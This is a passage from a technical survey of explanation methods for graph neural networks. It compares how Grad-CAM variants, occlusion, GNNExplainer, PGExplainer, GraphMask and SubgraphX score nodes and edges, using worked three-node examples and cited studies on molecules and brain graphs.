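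Grad-CAM also runs on networks with other readouts, but there averaging the gradients over nodes affects the scores. With a maximum readout, only the node with the largest value in each channel receives a gradient, but Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all nodes and multiplies the result by each node's value. The node with the second-largest value in a channel can therefore get almost as much credit as the node with the largest, even though the readout discarded its value.

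### Whose features does a score describe?

In the three-node example, c scores 1 although its feature is 0, because its embedding contains only the message from b. Setting b's feature to 0 makes the sums at a, b and c equal to 2, 2 and 0, and the Grad-CAM scores take the same values. This leaves b's own score unchanged and reduces c's from 1 to 0.

A node can rank first because of its neighbours alone. For example, suppose a star graph has a central node with feature 0 and three outer nodes with feature 1. One layer adds the neighbours' features to each node's own, and the logit is the sum of the resulting embeddings. The centre's embedding is 3 and each outer node's is 1, so these are their Grad-CAM scores. Gradient times input on the features gives 0 to the centre and 2 to each outer node. Both sets of scores add up to the logit of 6, but Grad-CAM divides it among the nodes that hold the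 information at the readout, while gradient times input divides it among the nodes the information came from.

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* objects that CAM and Grad-CAM assume that final embeddings reflect the importance of the input, which may be false. *BAGEL* lists the same assumption in its definition of CAM. The objection is right about single nodes, but the scores are more useful if each is read as belonging to a neighbourhood. That may be precise enough for a chemist who wants to know roughly which part of a molecule mattered, even if the highlighted area includes an atom next to the relevant group. It is not precise enough for deciding which atom to replace.

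The neighbourhood grows with each layer. Consider a ring of six atoms with no other neighbours, and a three-layer GCN whose ReLUs are all active and whose weight matrices leave the features unchanged. Each atom has d = 3, including its self-edge, so in each layer it receives a third of its own vector and a third of each neighbour's. After three layers, the ring's atoms have the following weights in one atom's embedding:

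| Distance from the scored atom | Number of atoms | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7/27 (26%) |
| 1 | 2 | 12/27 (44%) |
| 2 | 2 | 6/27 (22%) |
| 3 | 1 | 2/27 (7%) |

The atom's own features thus account for about a quarter of the embedding that determines its score. Their share is a third after one layer and 21% after five. Training can change these proportions greatly, because the weight matrices determine which features each layer preserves.

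Brain graphs are a harder case because they have few nodes and many edges. Each of the five layers that Arslan and colleagues used can combine regions up to nine steps apart, so a final embedding can draw on regions up to 45 steps away. Their graph has only 55 regions, so every embedding can almost certainly draw on all of them. Information from different regions is mixed even before the first layer, because each region's features are its connections to the other regions. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of the graph structure from that of the node features remains important. Their four highest-scoring regions all belong to the default mode network, a group of regions active at rest, where earlier research had found sex differences. This makes the map plausible, but it doesn't show that the information came from those four regions.

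No one seems to have directly measured how far Grad-CAM scores spread in trained networks as depth increases. One could plant a feature at a known node, train networks of different depths and record how much of the total score falls on that node. For now, the receptive field gives only an upper limit on the spread.

### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM can also be computed at an earlier layer, where each node's embedding covers a smaller neighbourhood. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* notes that this requires substituting the embeddings of the chosen layer. At layer zero, the embeddings are the nodes' input features, which have not yet been mixed with those of their neighbours.

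At earlier layers, nodes no longer share the same gradient, so averaging the gradients distorts the scores. In the three-node example, the gradients with respect to the features of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the features gives scores of 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Node a ranks first although the logit does not change with its feature. With a single feature per node and a positive average gradient, Grad-CAM at the input always ranks nodes by the size of that feature, regardless of how the feature affects the output.

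Kim and Ye (2020), in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, nevertheless argue that the input layer is the meaningful choice for brain regions, because it links the scores directly to the input nodes. They also classified people by sex, with a GIN, and gave each region a single feature equal to 1 that marks its identity. Each channel at the input then belongs to one region. They sum the gradients over nodes instead of averaging them and leave out the ReLU, so the score of region j is

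score(j) = Σ ∂z/∂x(i,j), summed over all regions i

Only the term with i = j concerns the marker in the region that carries it. The other terms describe how the logit would respond if another region i started to carry region j's marker. The formula avoids mixing through message passing, but most of its terms concern inputs that are zero in every brain graph. Gradient times input would keep only the term with i = j.

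Pope and colleagues also tried a compromise that averages the maps from every graph layer. Jaume and colleagues adopted it for their three layers because it gives smoother scores. Smoothness is a weak reason, since neighbouring nodes already have similar scores when their embeddings overlap. The average also uses raw scores, so layers with larger values influence it more. Scores from different layers refer to neighbourhoods of different sizes, which makes it harder to say what their average measures.

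### What the ReLU hides

Pope and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only positive influences on the class. As a result, a node with strong evidence against the class looks the same as an irrelevant one. If two nodes have scores of 4 and −3 before the ReLU, the logit under a sum readout is 1, but the map shows 4 and 0. A chemist therefore can't use such a map for the class "toxic" to find atoms that make a molecule less toxic.

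The ReLU can also leave the map blank. Suppose the three-node network has a second class whose channel weights are −1 and 1. Its scores are −2, −2 and −1 before the ReLU and all 0 afterwards, even though all three nodes count against the class. Keeping the signs and showing negative scores in a different colour avoids both problems, and the derivation of CAM does not require the ReLU.

In a two-class classifier, the ReLU also makes the maps for the two classes hardly overlap. When the network trains with a softmax and cross-entropy loss, each step changes the two classes' weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts. If the weights start small, each vector ends up close to the negative of the other. A node's two scores then have opposite signs, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero.

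This probably explains why Pope and colleagues found almost no overlap between the class maps at the last layer. It would also explain why the share of highlighted nodes found in only one map fell to 29–60% when they averaged over layers. A node can count towards one class at the first layer and the other at the third, which puts it in both averaged maps. A clear contrast between the classes is therefore poor evidence that either map is right.

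### Node classification and edges

Averaging over nodes makes sense for a graph-level prediction because a mean or sum readout treats all nodes alike. A node-level prediction depends directly on one final embedding. If the network classifies node v with a linear classifier, the gradient is w(k) at v and 0 at every other node. The average is w(k)/n, and Grad-CAM applies it to all nodes:

score(u) = ReLU(Σ w(k) · h(u,k)) / n

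Apart from the ReLU, the factor 1/n and any constant in the classifier, the Grad-CAM score of node u is the logit that the network would give to u itself. The map shows which nodes the network would put in the class, and it is the same whichever node v is being explained.

Suppose the three-node network classifies each node separately, with channel 1 minus channel 2 as the logit, and we want to explain its prediction for c. The average gradients are 1/3 for channel 1 and −1/3 for channel 2, so the scores are 2/3 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c. Node a scores twice as high as c, although a's feature cannot reach c in one layer. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* says that Grad-CAM cannot explain node classification, but the formula still returns scores for it, which is arguably worse than returning none.

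Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, tested an edge version of Grad-CAM on a node-level task and a graph-level task. They computed Grad-CAM scores for the messages that nodes send, and scored each edge by adding the scores of its two endpoints, without a ReLU. On the node-level task, which used planted house shapes, 20% of the true edges were among the five highest-scoring edges, compared with 15% for random scores. On the graph-level task, recognising molecules with a benzene ring, Grad-CAM found 88% of the ring's edges, compared with 36% for random scores.

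The two tasks used different architectures, so the kind of prediction may not be the only cause of the gap. But scoring each edge by the sum of the plain gradients at its endpoints found 91% of the house edges, so that network's gradients evidently contained the information needed to find them. Averaging the gradients over a graph of several hundred nodes is a likely reason Grad-CAM lost that information.

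Adding the scores of the endpoints has another drawback, which also affects graph-level predictions. An edge between two high-scoring nodes ranks high even if the logit doesn't respond to anything that passes along it. In the three-node network, only c is on the slope, and only b sends it a message. The gradients for the messages from a, b and c are thus 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 1/3. Multiplying this average by the messages 2, 1 and 0 gives 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b and 0 for c. Edge a–b therefore scores 1 and edge b–c scores 1/3, while the edge gradients from the previous section, 0 and 1, rank them in the opposite order.

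### Different formulas under one name

Researchers use the name Grad-CAM for several formulas that differ in more than the choice of layer. In *DS-GCNs*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans divided into 116 regions. They multiplied each region's embedding by that region's own gradient, without averaging the gradients over regions. *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Built by Multiscale Atlases for Brain Disorder Diagnosis* (2022) likewise multiplies the gradient map by the feature map, element by element.

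| Work | Gradient that weights a node's embedding | Layer | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Average over nodes | Last, or maps averaged over all layers | Yes |
| Jaume and colleagues | Average over nodes | Maps averaged over all layers | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Average over nodes | Last | Yes |
| Kim and Ye | Sum over nodes | Input | No |
| Kasanishi and colleagues | Average over nodes, then a sum over an edge's endpoints | Messages of a chosen step | No |
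| Xing and colleagues | The node's own | Output of the recurrent graph layer | Yes |
| *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Built by Multiscale Atlases for Brain Disorder Diagnosis* | The node's own | Graph layers at several scales | Yes |

The averaged and unaveraged formulas agree at the last layer before a mean or sum readout, but they can differ widely at other layers. At the input of the three-node network, the averaged formula gives scores of 4/3, 2/3 and 0, while the unaveraged formula, which is gradient times input there, gives 0, 1 and 0.

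The unaveraged formula may well suit brain graphs better. Every scan has the same regions, so a classifier can receive them in a fixed order and learn separate weights for each one, such as the left hippocampus. Averaging the gradients over regions would then erase the distinctions it had learned. But a reader who sees the name Grad-CAM will probably assume the study averaged the gradients.

*A Computationally Efficient Hybrid Neural Network Architecture for Porous Media* (2023) departs further from the original Grad-CAM. Its nodes represent pores in a material. It starts the backward pass at one target node and derives each pore's importance from the gradient of the embeddings. The scores describe each pore's influence on that target, so they depend on the choice of target.

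Jaume and colleagues also adapted Grad-CAM++, which gives each node its own weight when averaging gradients. The weights depend on second and third derivatives of the logit. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, so the formula needs a smooth function of the logit, such as its exponential. With a mean readout, all nodes still get the same weight at the last layer because they share the same gradient. The weights can change the balance between channels there but can't favor one node over another, which may partly explain why Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produced very similar maps in their study.

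Unlike the others, Xing and colleagues differentiate the probability of Alzheimer's disease instead of the logit. They then average the maps over all test subjects. With a sigmoid output, the factor p(1 − p) from the previous section weights each person's map. The factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.007 at 0.993, so, other things being equal, a person about whom the network is undecided counts about 36 times as much in the average as one it classifies that confidently. The average map ranks the left hippocampus highest, which is plausible for Alzheimer's disease, but it mostly describes the network's borderline cases.

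## How do occlusion and masking methods score nodes and edges?

Occlusion scores a node or edge without gradients. It removes that node or edge, runs the network again and subtracts the new logit from the original one. The score is positive if the removed part supported the class and negative if it counted against the class.

In the three-node network, the logit is the sum of min(s, 2) over the nodes. Setting a's feature to 0 leaves every sum at 1, so the logit falls from 5 to 3 and a scores 2. Setting b's feature to 0 leaves sums of 2, 2 and 0, so b scores 1. Node c scores 0 because its feature is already 0. Deleting a node together with its edges gives different scores:

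| Removed part | New logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a | 3 | 2 |
| Feature of b | 4 | 1 |
| Feature of c | 5 | 0 |
| Node a and its edge | 2 | 3 |
| Node b and its edges | 2 | 3 |
| Node c and its edge | 4 | 1 |
| Edge a–b | 4 | 1 |
| Edge b–c | 4 | 1 |

The node scores differ because a blanked node still has an embedding. After a's feature becomes 0, its embedding still contains b's message and adds 1 to the logit. Deleting a removes that contribution too, so a's deletion score is 2 + 1 = 3. Node b still adds 2 after blanking and c still adds 1, which explains the other two differences. In a network with several layers, a blanked node also continues to pass messages between its neighbours, while deleting it stops them from passing through it.

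The score also depends on the readout. If the three-node network averaged the nodes' contributions instead of adding them, the logit would be 5/3. Deleting c would leave two nodes that contribute 2 each, so the logit would rise to 2. c would then get a negative score because it lowers the average, even though nothing about it counts against the class.

### What replaces the removed part?

Occluding a feature usually means setting it to 0, so a feature that is already 0 always scores 0, as it does in integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Replacing the feature with values from other nodes avoids this, but the score then depends on which values the explainer draws.

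Edges can similarly be deleted or kept with their messages set to zero. He and colleagues define edge occlusion as the output on the full graph minus the output with the edge deleted. In a GCN, deleting b–c also changes the weight on a's message to b, whereas keeping the edge and zeroing its message does not. This difference also matters when such removals are used to test explanations. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) replace messages with random vectors of the same length, because zeroing messages shrinks the numbers that later layers receive.

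### One part at a time

Occluding every node takes one forward pass per node, plus one for the original graph. MUTAG, a collection of molecules tested for causing mutations, contains 4,337 graphs and 131,488 atoms in the version used in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Explaining all of it takes about 136,000 forward passes, or about 31 per molecule. That is practical for molecules, but *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* describes occlusion as too computationally demanding for question-answering graphs with thousands of edges.

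A more serious limitation is that occlusion tests each part while all the others are still present. Blanking a alone lowers the logit by 2 and blanking b alone lowers it by 1, but blanking both lowers it by 5. The sums at a and b are above 2, so when one feature is blanked, the other partly compensates. If either of two neighbours could produce the prediction alone, both would score 0.

The obvious remedy is to remove sets of nodes or edges, but trying every set is impractical because a graph with only 30 edges has more than a billion subsets of edges. The methods in the rest of this section find a good subset in different ways, without trying them all.

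### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of deciding whether to keep it. Ying and colleagues start from the mutual information between the prediction and a subgraph, which measures how much the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the predicted label. Because the network is fixed, maximising this is the same as minimising the uncertainty that remains. In practice they minimise a cross-entropy loss instead. With the two most common penalties, as He and colleagues write them out, it is

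loss = −log p(c | masked graph) + α · Σ ω(i,j) + β · H(ω)

Here c is the predicted class and ω(i,j) is the weight of an edge. The first term is small if the model still predicts class c for the masked graph. The second is the size penalty, which increases with the total edge weight. H is the average over edges of −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω). This entropy penalty is largest at ω = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight toward 0 or 1.

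To keep the weights between 0 and 1, the explainer computes each one as the sigmoid of an unrestricted number m. At each step, it multiplies the messages by the weights and runs the trained network. A backward pass then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each m, and the optimiser changes the m values slightly to reduce the loss, while the network's parameters stay fixed. Ying and colleagues use 100 to 300 steps and a size penalty of α = 0.005.

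Let w be the weight of a–b and v the weight of b–c in the three-node network. The masked logit is then

z = 2 + min(1 + 2w, 2) + v

The weight w can fall from 1 to 0.5 without changing the logit, but reducing v at all lowers it. Suppose both weights start at 0.8, α is 0.005 and there is no entropy penalty. The logit is 4.8, and the first term of the loss has a derivative of 0 with respect to w and −0.008 with respect to v. The size penalty adds 0.005 to each derivative, so gradient descent lowers w and raises v, stopping at w = 0.5 and v close to 1.

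The size penalty can reverse this ranking:

| α | Weight of a–b | Weight of b–c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network is so confident about this graph that lowering the logit from 5 to 4 increases the first term by only 0.011. A penalty of 0.02 outweighs that increase, so it is worth dropping b–c altogether. The same α can therefore be mild on one graph and severe on another, depending on the network's confidence.

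The entropy penalty makes the result depend on the weights' starting values. With α = 0.005 and β = 1, both weights rise towards 1 if they start at 0.6 and fall towards 0 if they start at 0.4, because the entropy term outweighs the prediction term. Implementations usually choose the starting values at random.

Ying and colleagues also report a surprisingly low learning rate of 0.001 with the Adam optimiser, which typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. If this value is right, 300 steps would change m by about 0.3, enough to move a weight from 0.5 to 0.57. The final order of the edges could then depend heavily on the starting values.

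After the optimisation, Ying and colleagues remove edges below a threshold, using the highest one that doesn't shrink the explanation below a chosen minimum size. For a node-level prediction, they keep only the connected piece that contains the explained node. On synthetic graphs they set the minimum size to that of the planted structure, which a user with real data wouldn't know. For molecules and discussion threads they set it to 10.

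GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over features, shared by all nodes in the explanation. Multiplying a feature by a mask would overlook values near zero, so the method mixes the actual value x with a value r drawn from the data:

masked value = r + (x − r) · F

The network receives the actual value when F = 1 and the random one when F = 0. An actual value of 0 can therefore count as important if replacing it changes the prediction.

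Minimizing the loss gives weights near 0 to both irrelevant edges and edges that count against class c. Masking either kind lowers the size penalty, and masking an edge that counts against c also raises the probability of c. Occlusion would distinguish them by giving irrelevant edges a score of 0 and edges that count against c a negative score.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for every prediction. PGExplainer (Luo et al.) instead trains one small neural network to produce masks for many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the final embeddings of the two endpoints and returns a number ω, whose sigmoid is the probability of keeping the edge. For node classification, the network also takes the embedding of the node being explained, so the same edge can receive different scores for different nodes.

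Training requires a mask that is nearly on or off but still has a gradient. PGExplainer draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes

mask = sigmoid((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

For ω = 2, the probability of keeping the edge is 0.88. If ε = 0.3, the mask is 0.56 at temperature τ = 5, 0.64 at τ = 2, and almost 1 as τ approaches 0. Lower temperatures push mask values closer to 0 or 1 but make training harder, so Luo and colleagues lower τ only from 5 to 2.

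Each training step scores all edges of a graph, samples one or more masks and runs the frozen GNN on each masked graph. The loss compares the class probabilities for the masked graphs with those for the original and adds size and entropy penalties. The gradient of this loss passes back through the GNN and the masks to the explainer's weights. Luo and colleagues repeat this for 30 passes over the training graphs. They then explain a new graph without further optimisation by running the GNN once for its embeddings, scoring the edges and taking those with the highest ω.

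PGExplainer's scores can depend only on the node embeddings. In the three-node network, a and b both have the embedding (3, 1) and c has (1, 0), so the explainer receives (3, 1, 3, 1) for a–b and (3, 1, 1, 0) for b–c. Any other edge whose nodes have the same embeddings would get the same score, even if removing it had a different effect. PGExplainer also samples each edge independently, so it can't represent that a model needs one of two edges but not both.

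PGExplainer seems less sensitive to regularisation than GNNExplainer. On the synthetic datasets, it found the planted edges about as well without the size and entropy penalties as with them, except on one dataset where the entropy penalty was important.

### GraphMask

GraphMask, from *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, makes a separate decision for every message in every layer. It can therefore show that an edge mattered in the first layer but not in the second. If m is a message, g its gate and b a learned vector for that layer, the network receives

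g · m + (1 − g) · b

An open gate (g = 1) passes the message on unchanged, while a closed gate replaces it with b. The method leaves the edge in place because a GNN may need a certain number of incoming messages to keep its embeddings in their usual range, even if it doesn't need their content.

A small network computes each gate from the two endpoint embeddings and the message. It is trained to keep as few gates open as possible while keeping the difference between the original and masked outputs within a set tolerance. A multiplier on that difference grows when the difference exceeds the tolerance and shrinks when it is below the tolerance, so that more gates can close. During training, the gates are sampled from a distribution that includes exact zeros, so a closed gate lets no information through.

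To explain a graph, GraphMask first runs the original network and records its embeddings and messages. It computes all the gates from these records, then runs the network again with the gated messages. If the prediction is unchanged, GraphMask treats the replaced messages as superfluous.

With the baseline b fixed at 0, the three-node network needs only two of its four messages. The message from node b to node a is unnecessary because a's sum stays at 2 or more without it, and the message from c to b is already 0. Closing the gate from a to b or from b to c would lower the logit by 1. But if the baseline could be learned from this graph alone, a value of 1 would reproduce all three sums (3, 3 and 1) with every gate closed, and GraphMask would mark every message as unnecessary. Training on many graphs guards against this because a constant that suits one graph will usually fail on others.

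Training on many graphs also addresses what the paper calls hindsight bias, in which an explainer that optimises a mask for one known prediction may find a small subgraph that gives the same output, even though the model used much more of the graph. The paper tests this with a star graph whose edges are coloured. The network is given two colours and predicts whether the first colour has more edges than the second, so every edge of either colour matters.

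GNNExplainer kept hardly more than one edge of the winning colour. Its precision was 100%, but its recall of the relevant edges was 16.8%, almost the same as that of an exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient set. A version of GraphMask optimised separately for each graph had a recall of 26.2%, while the usual version had a recall of 100% and a precision of 98.8%. Integrated gradients, which needs no training, had a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 88.3%.

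The task was built to expose this bias, so the size of the gap may differ on other problems. A single edge is enough to produce the prediction, which is the criterion in GNNExplainer's loss, so the answer is not exactly wrong. But it poorly explains a network that works by counting.

### SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which searches directly for a connected subgraph. It starts with the whole graph and prunes one node at a time until the remaining subgraph is within a maximum size. The possible prunings form a tree, and Monte Carlo tree search selects which branches to try.

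SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a gain among players. The whole subgraph is one player, and each remaining node is another. The score is the average change in the model's output when the subgraph joins a group S of the other players:

φ = Σ |S|! · (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! · (f(S with the subgraph) − f(S))

P is the set of all players, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes the subgraph. For an L-layer GNN, Yuan and colleagues include only players within L steps of the subgraph, and they sample groups instead of trying them all. The distance limit is an approximation for graph-level predictions, because a nonlinear classifier after the readout can make distant nodes interact.

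Suppose we want the best connected subgraph of two nodes in the graph a–b–c, and we set the features of absent nodes to zero. Removing b would disconnect the graph, so the candidates are {a, b} and {b, c}. Each candidate's score is the average of the logit it gives alone and the amount it adds to the logit when combined with the remaining node. The nodes a and b give a logit of 5 alone, and adding them to c raises the logit from 0 to 5, so {a, b} scores (5 + 5)/2 = 5. The nodes b and c give 3 alone, and adding them to a raises the logit from 4 to 5, so {b, c} scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

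At each branch, the search chooses the pruning with the largest value of

Q + λ · R · √N / (1 + C)

R is the Shapley value of the subgraph left after a pruning, C counts how often the search has chosen that pruning, N is the sum of C over all prunings at that branch, and Q is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through that pruning. If the search tries {b, c} first, it records Q = 2. With λ = 1, the next values are 2 + 2 · 1/2 = 3 for {b, c} and 0 + 5 · 1/1 = 5 for {a, b}, so the search tries {a, b} next. After the last iteration, it returns the best final subgraph it has found.

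SubgraphX needs much more computation on larger graphs. Reducing a molecule from 30 atoms to 10 means scoring up to 410 subgraphs on the first path alone. With 100 sampled groups per subgraph and two forward passes per group, that is up to 82,000 passes. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* says that SubgraphX can't handle large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially. The search actually visits only part of that tree, but with a fixed budget it covers a smaller fraction as the graph grows.

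Yuan and colleagues restrict SubgraphX's search to connected subgraphs because people find them easier to understand. This is sensible when one chemical group is responsible for the prediction. If two separate groups are responsible, SubgraphX must either leave one out or include the atoms between them.

### Cost, settings and randomness

| Method | Work to explain one graph | Main settings | Source of randomness | Gradients |
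|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node occlusion | One forward pass per node, plus one | Replacement | None with a fixed replacement | None |
| GNNExplainer | 100–300 forward and backward passes | Penalties, steps, threshold | Starting mask | For every explanation |
| PGExplainer | One forward pass and a score per edge | Penalties, temperature, training graphs | Training | In training |
| GraphMask | Two forward passes and a score per message | Tolerance, training graphs | Training | In training |
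| SubgraphX | Often thousands of forward passes | Size, λ, iterations, samples | Sampled groups | None |

Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, excluding PGExplainer's training time. Including it would reduce the advantage but might not remove it. If training samples one mask per graph in each of its 30 rounds, it needs 30 forward and backward passes per graph, compared with 100 to 300 for GNNExplainer. The comparison also depends on how many masks are sampled per graph and how many graphs PGExplainer needs for training.

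A mask method may give different scores each time someone runs it on the same trained model, whereas saliency and Grad-CAM give the same scores apart from rounding. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) examined how much GNNExplainer's feature scores vary in a task that every network solved perfectly.

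The networks had to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes: Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose edges are placed at random, and Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have very many edges. Each node's features were its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are joined to each other) and its core number (how deep it lies in a densely connected part of the graph). The researchers trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers and averaged GNNExplainer's feature scores over the nodes of each graph.

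All the GNNs reached 100% accuracy, but the scores changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the embeddings and the random seed. The GINs' scores varied most from graph to graph. Only the clustering coefficient had a consistently low score. Core number and neighbour degree often scored as high as degree or higher, although Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov had expected degree to matter most because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. The scores also changed with the seed and settings when the GNNs classified rewired versions of four real networks, including the Internet and the connections between US airports.

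The variation between seeds is a good reason not to draw general conclusions from one GNNExplainer run, but it doesn't show that the explainer caused the variation. Changing the seed also produced a newly trained network, which may have used different features to reach the same accuracy. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge both possibilities. Running GNNExplainer with many seeds on one fixed network would isolate the variation caused by the explainer.

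The expectation about degree may also be wrong. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph is added with three edges, almost every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A network could therefore separate the classes by core number alone, and a high score for core number could be correct.

### Gradients inside the mask methods

Kakkad and colleagues list GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask and SubgraphX as perturbation methods, and describe gradient methods as white-box because they need the model's gradients. GNNExplainer is also white-box by this criterion, since it needs a backward pass through the model to update its mask. PGExplainer and GraphMask need such passes during training and also read the model's embeddings. Only occlusion and SubgraphX need just the model's outputs.

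GNNExplainer gives edges fractional weights, which avoids the discreteness that made Ying and colleagues doubt gradients, but it still has to differentiate through those weights. Accordingly, He and colleagues say that edge gradients govern its optimisation. The prediction term raises an edge's weight where the gradient is positive and lowers it where the gradient is negative, and the effect of the penalties is added to this.

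Gradient methods differ from occlusion and masking methods mostly in what they measure about the same model. For the edge a–b, the edge gradient is 0 because a small change in the edge's weight doesn't affect the logit. GNNExplainer can give the edge a weight of 0.5 because that is the lowest weight that leaves the logit unchanged. Occlusion gives it a score of 1 because removing the edge lowers the logit by 1.

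## When do gradients and removal give the same answer?

For the edge a–b, the gradient of 0 and the occlusion score of 1 are both correct, because the logit doesn't fall at a constant rate as the edge's weight goes from 1 to 0. When the rate is constant, the gradient at the starting point gives the whole effect of removal. In any linear network, the rate is constant for node features, but it may not be for edges.

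### Setting a feature to zero

Suppose that the feature x(i) drops to 0 and all other features stay the same. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the logit along its slope at the actual input and predicts

z(x with x(i) = 0) ≈ z(x) − x(i) · ∂z/∂x(i)

The occlusion score is the original logit minus the new one, so it is approximately x(i) · ∂z/∂x(i), which is gradient times input. In a linear network the approximation is exact. If each node in a–b–c contributes s to the logit instead of min(s, 2), the logit is 7, and the two methods agree:

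| Feature | Contribution to the logit | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | s | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| b = 1 | s | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| c = 0 | s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 2 | min(s, 2) | 0 | 2 | 8/3 |
| b = 1 | min(s, 2) | 1 | 1 | 7/3 |
| c = 0 | min(s, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an exact relation for the nonlinear case. A feature's occlusion score equals its value times the average gradient as that feature alone moves from 0 to its value. With min(s, 2), the gradient for a's feature is 2 while the feature is between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. The average is 1, and multiplying it by the feature's value of 2 gives the occlusion score of 2. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of this path. Integrated gradients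 also averages the gradient, but it moves all the features together, which is why its scores differ from both.

Gradient times input and occlusion can also agree in a nonlinear network. If the logit is x(1) · x(2), with values 2 and 3, both methods give each feature a score of 6, because the logit is linear in either feature when the other is fixed. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes gradient times input as the first-order Taylor term for a feature, and occlusion as that term plus the feature's higher-order terms. However, the two scores add up to 12, twice the logit, so scores on which the methods agree aren't necessarily shares of the output.

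Plain saliency differs from occlusion even in the linear network, where it gives 2, 3 and 2. Ancona and colleagues explain why with two investments, which return 1.05 and 10 times the amount invested. Someone who puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second gets back $105,000 and $10,000, though an extra dollar would earn more in the second. Saliency compares the rates of return, while occlusion and gradient times input compare the total amounts returned. So a difference between saliency and occlusion doesn't by itself mean that either is faulty.

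Grad-CAM can exactly measure the effect of removing a node's final embedding and still disagree with occlusion of the node's features. If the last layer feeds a sum readout and a linear classifier, a node's Grad-CAM score at that layer, computed without the ReLU, equals the drop in the logit when the node's final embedding is set to zero. In the original three-node network, setting the embeddings of a, b and c to zero one at a time lowers the logit by 2, 2 and 1, which are the Grad-CAM scores. Blanking their features instead lowers it by 2, 1 and 0.

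### Removing several features

Agreement on single features doesn't extend to sets of them. Ancona and colleagues say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, its scores add up to the change in the output when all n are removed. In the three-node network with min(s, 2), blanking a and b together lowers the logit by 5. The occlusion scores for a and b add up to 3, their gradient-times-input scores to 1, and their integrated gradients to 5. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores.

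The researchers measured how close real networks come to this. For each of a thousand inputs, they drew a hundred random sets of features of each size and correlated the summed scores with the change in output when those features were removed. Occlusion's correlation was perfect for single features by construction, but it fell steadily as the sets grew. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same results, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. In the much deeper image classifier Inception V3, the gradient methods often got even the sign of the change wrong. The pattern probably carries over to GNNs because they use the same nonlinear functions, though none of the networks tested took graphs as input.

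### Edges that the network uses more than once

A GNN reads each feature once, at the input, but uses each edge in every layer. Consider two nodes, a and b, joined by an edge of weight ω. In each of two linear layers, a node replaces its value with its neighbour's value times ω. The feature of a travels to b and back, so it returns to a multiplied by ω². If that feature is 1 and the logit is a's final value, the logit is ω². At ω = 1, the logit's gradient with respect to ω is 2, but removing the edge lowers the logit by only 1, from 1 to 0.

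He and colleagues treat the two directions as separate edges. The walk a→b→a then uses each direction once, so the gradient and the removal effect are both 1 for each direction. In a three-layer network, however, the walk a→b→a→b uses the direction a→b twice, so the two differ again.

In a–b–c, two linear layers of the kind used so far give the logit

z = 3 + 6w + 3w² + 2v + v² + 2wv

where w is the weight of a–b and v the weight of b–c. With both at 1, z is 17. The gradient for w is 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, but setting w to 0 lowers the logit by 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. The difference of 3 is the coefficient of w², which the gradient counts twice.

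For this reason, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that a first-order analysis of edges is unsuitable. They take as many derivatives as the network has layers and score whole groups of edges. Their formula divides by the factorial of the number of times each edge occurs, so in the two-node example the second derivative of ω², which is 2, becomes 2/2! = 1. They then split each group's score among walks, which also show the layer in which the network used each edge.

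The layer-by-layer edge gradients of He and colleagues avoid the double counting while still scoring single edges. A walk passes through each layer once, so it uses each layer's copy of an edge's weight at most once. In a linear GNN, the logit is then linear in any one copy, and the layer-by-layer edge gradient equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer alone:

| Edge | Gradient, one shared weight | Removal from both layers | Layer 1, gradient or removal | Layer 2, gradient or removal |
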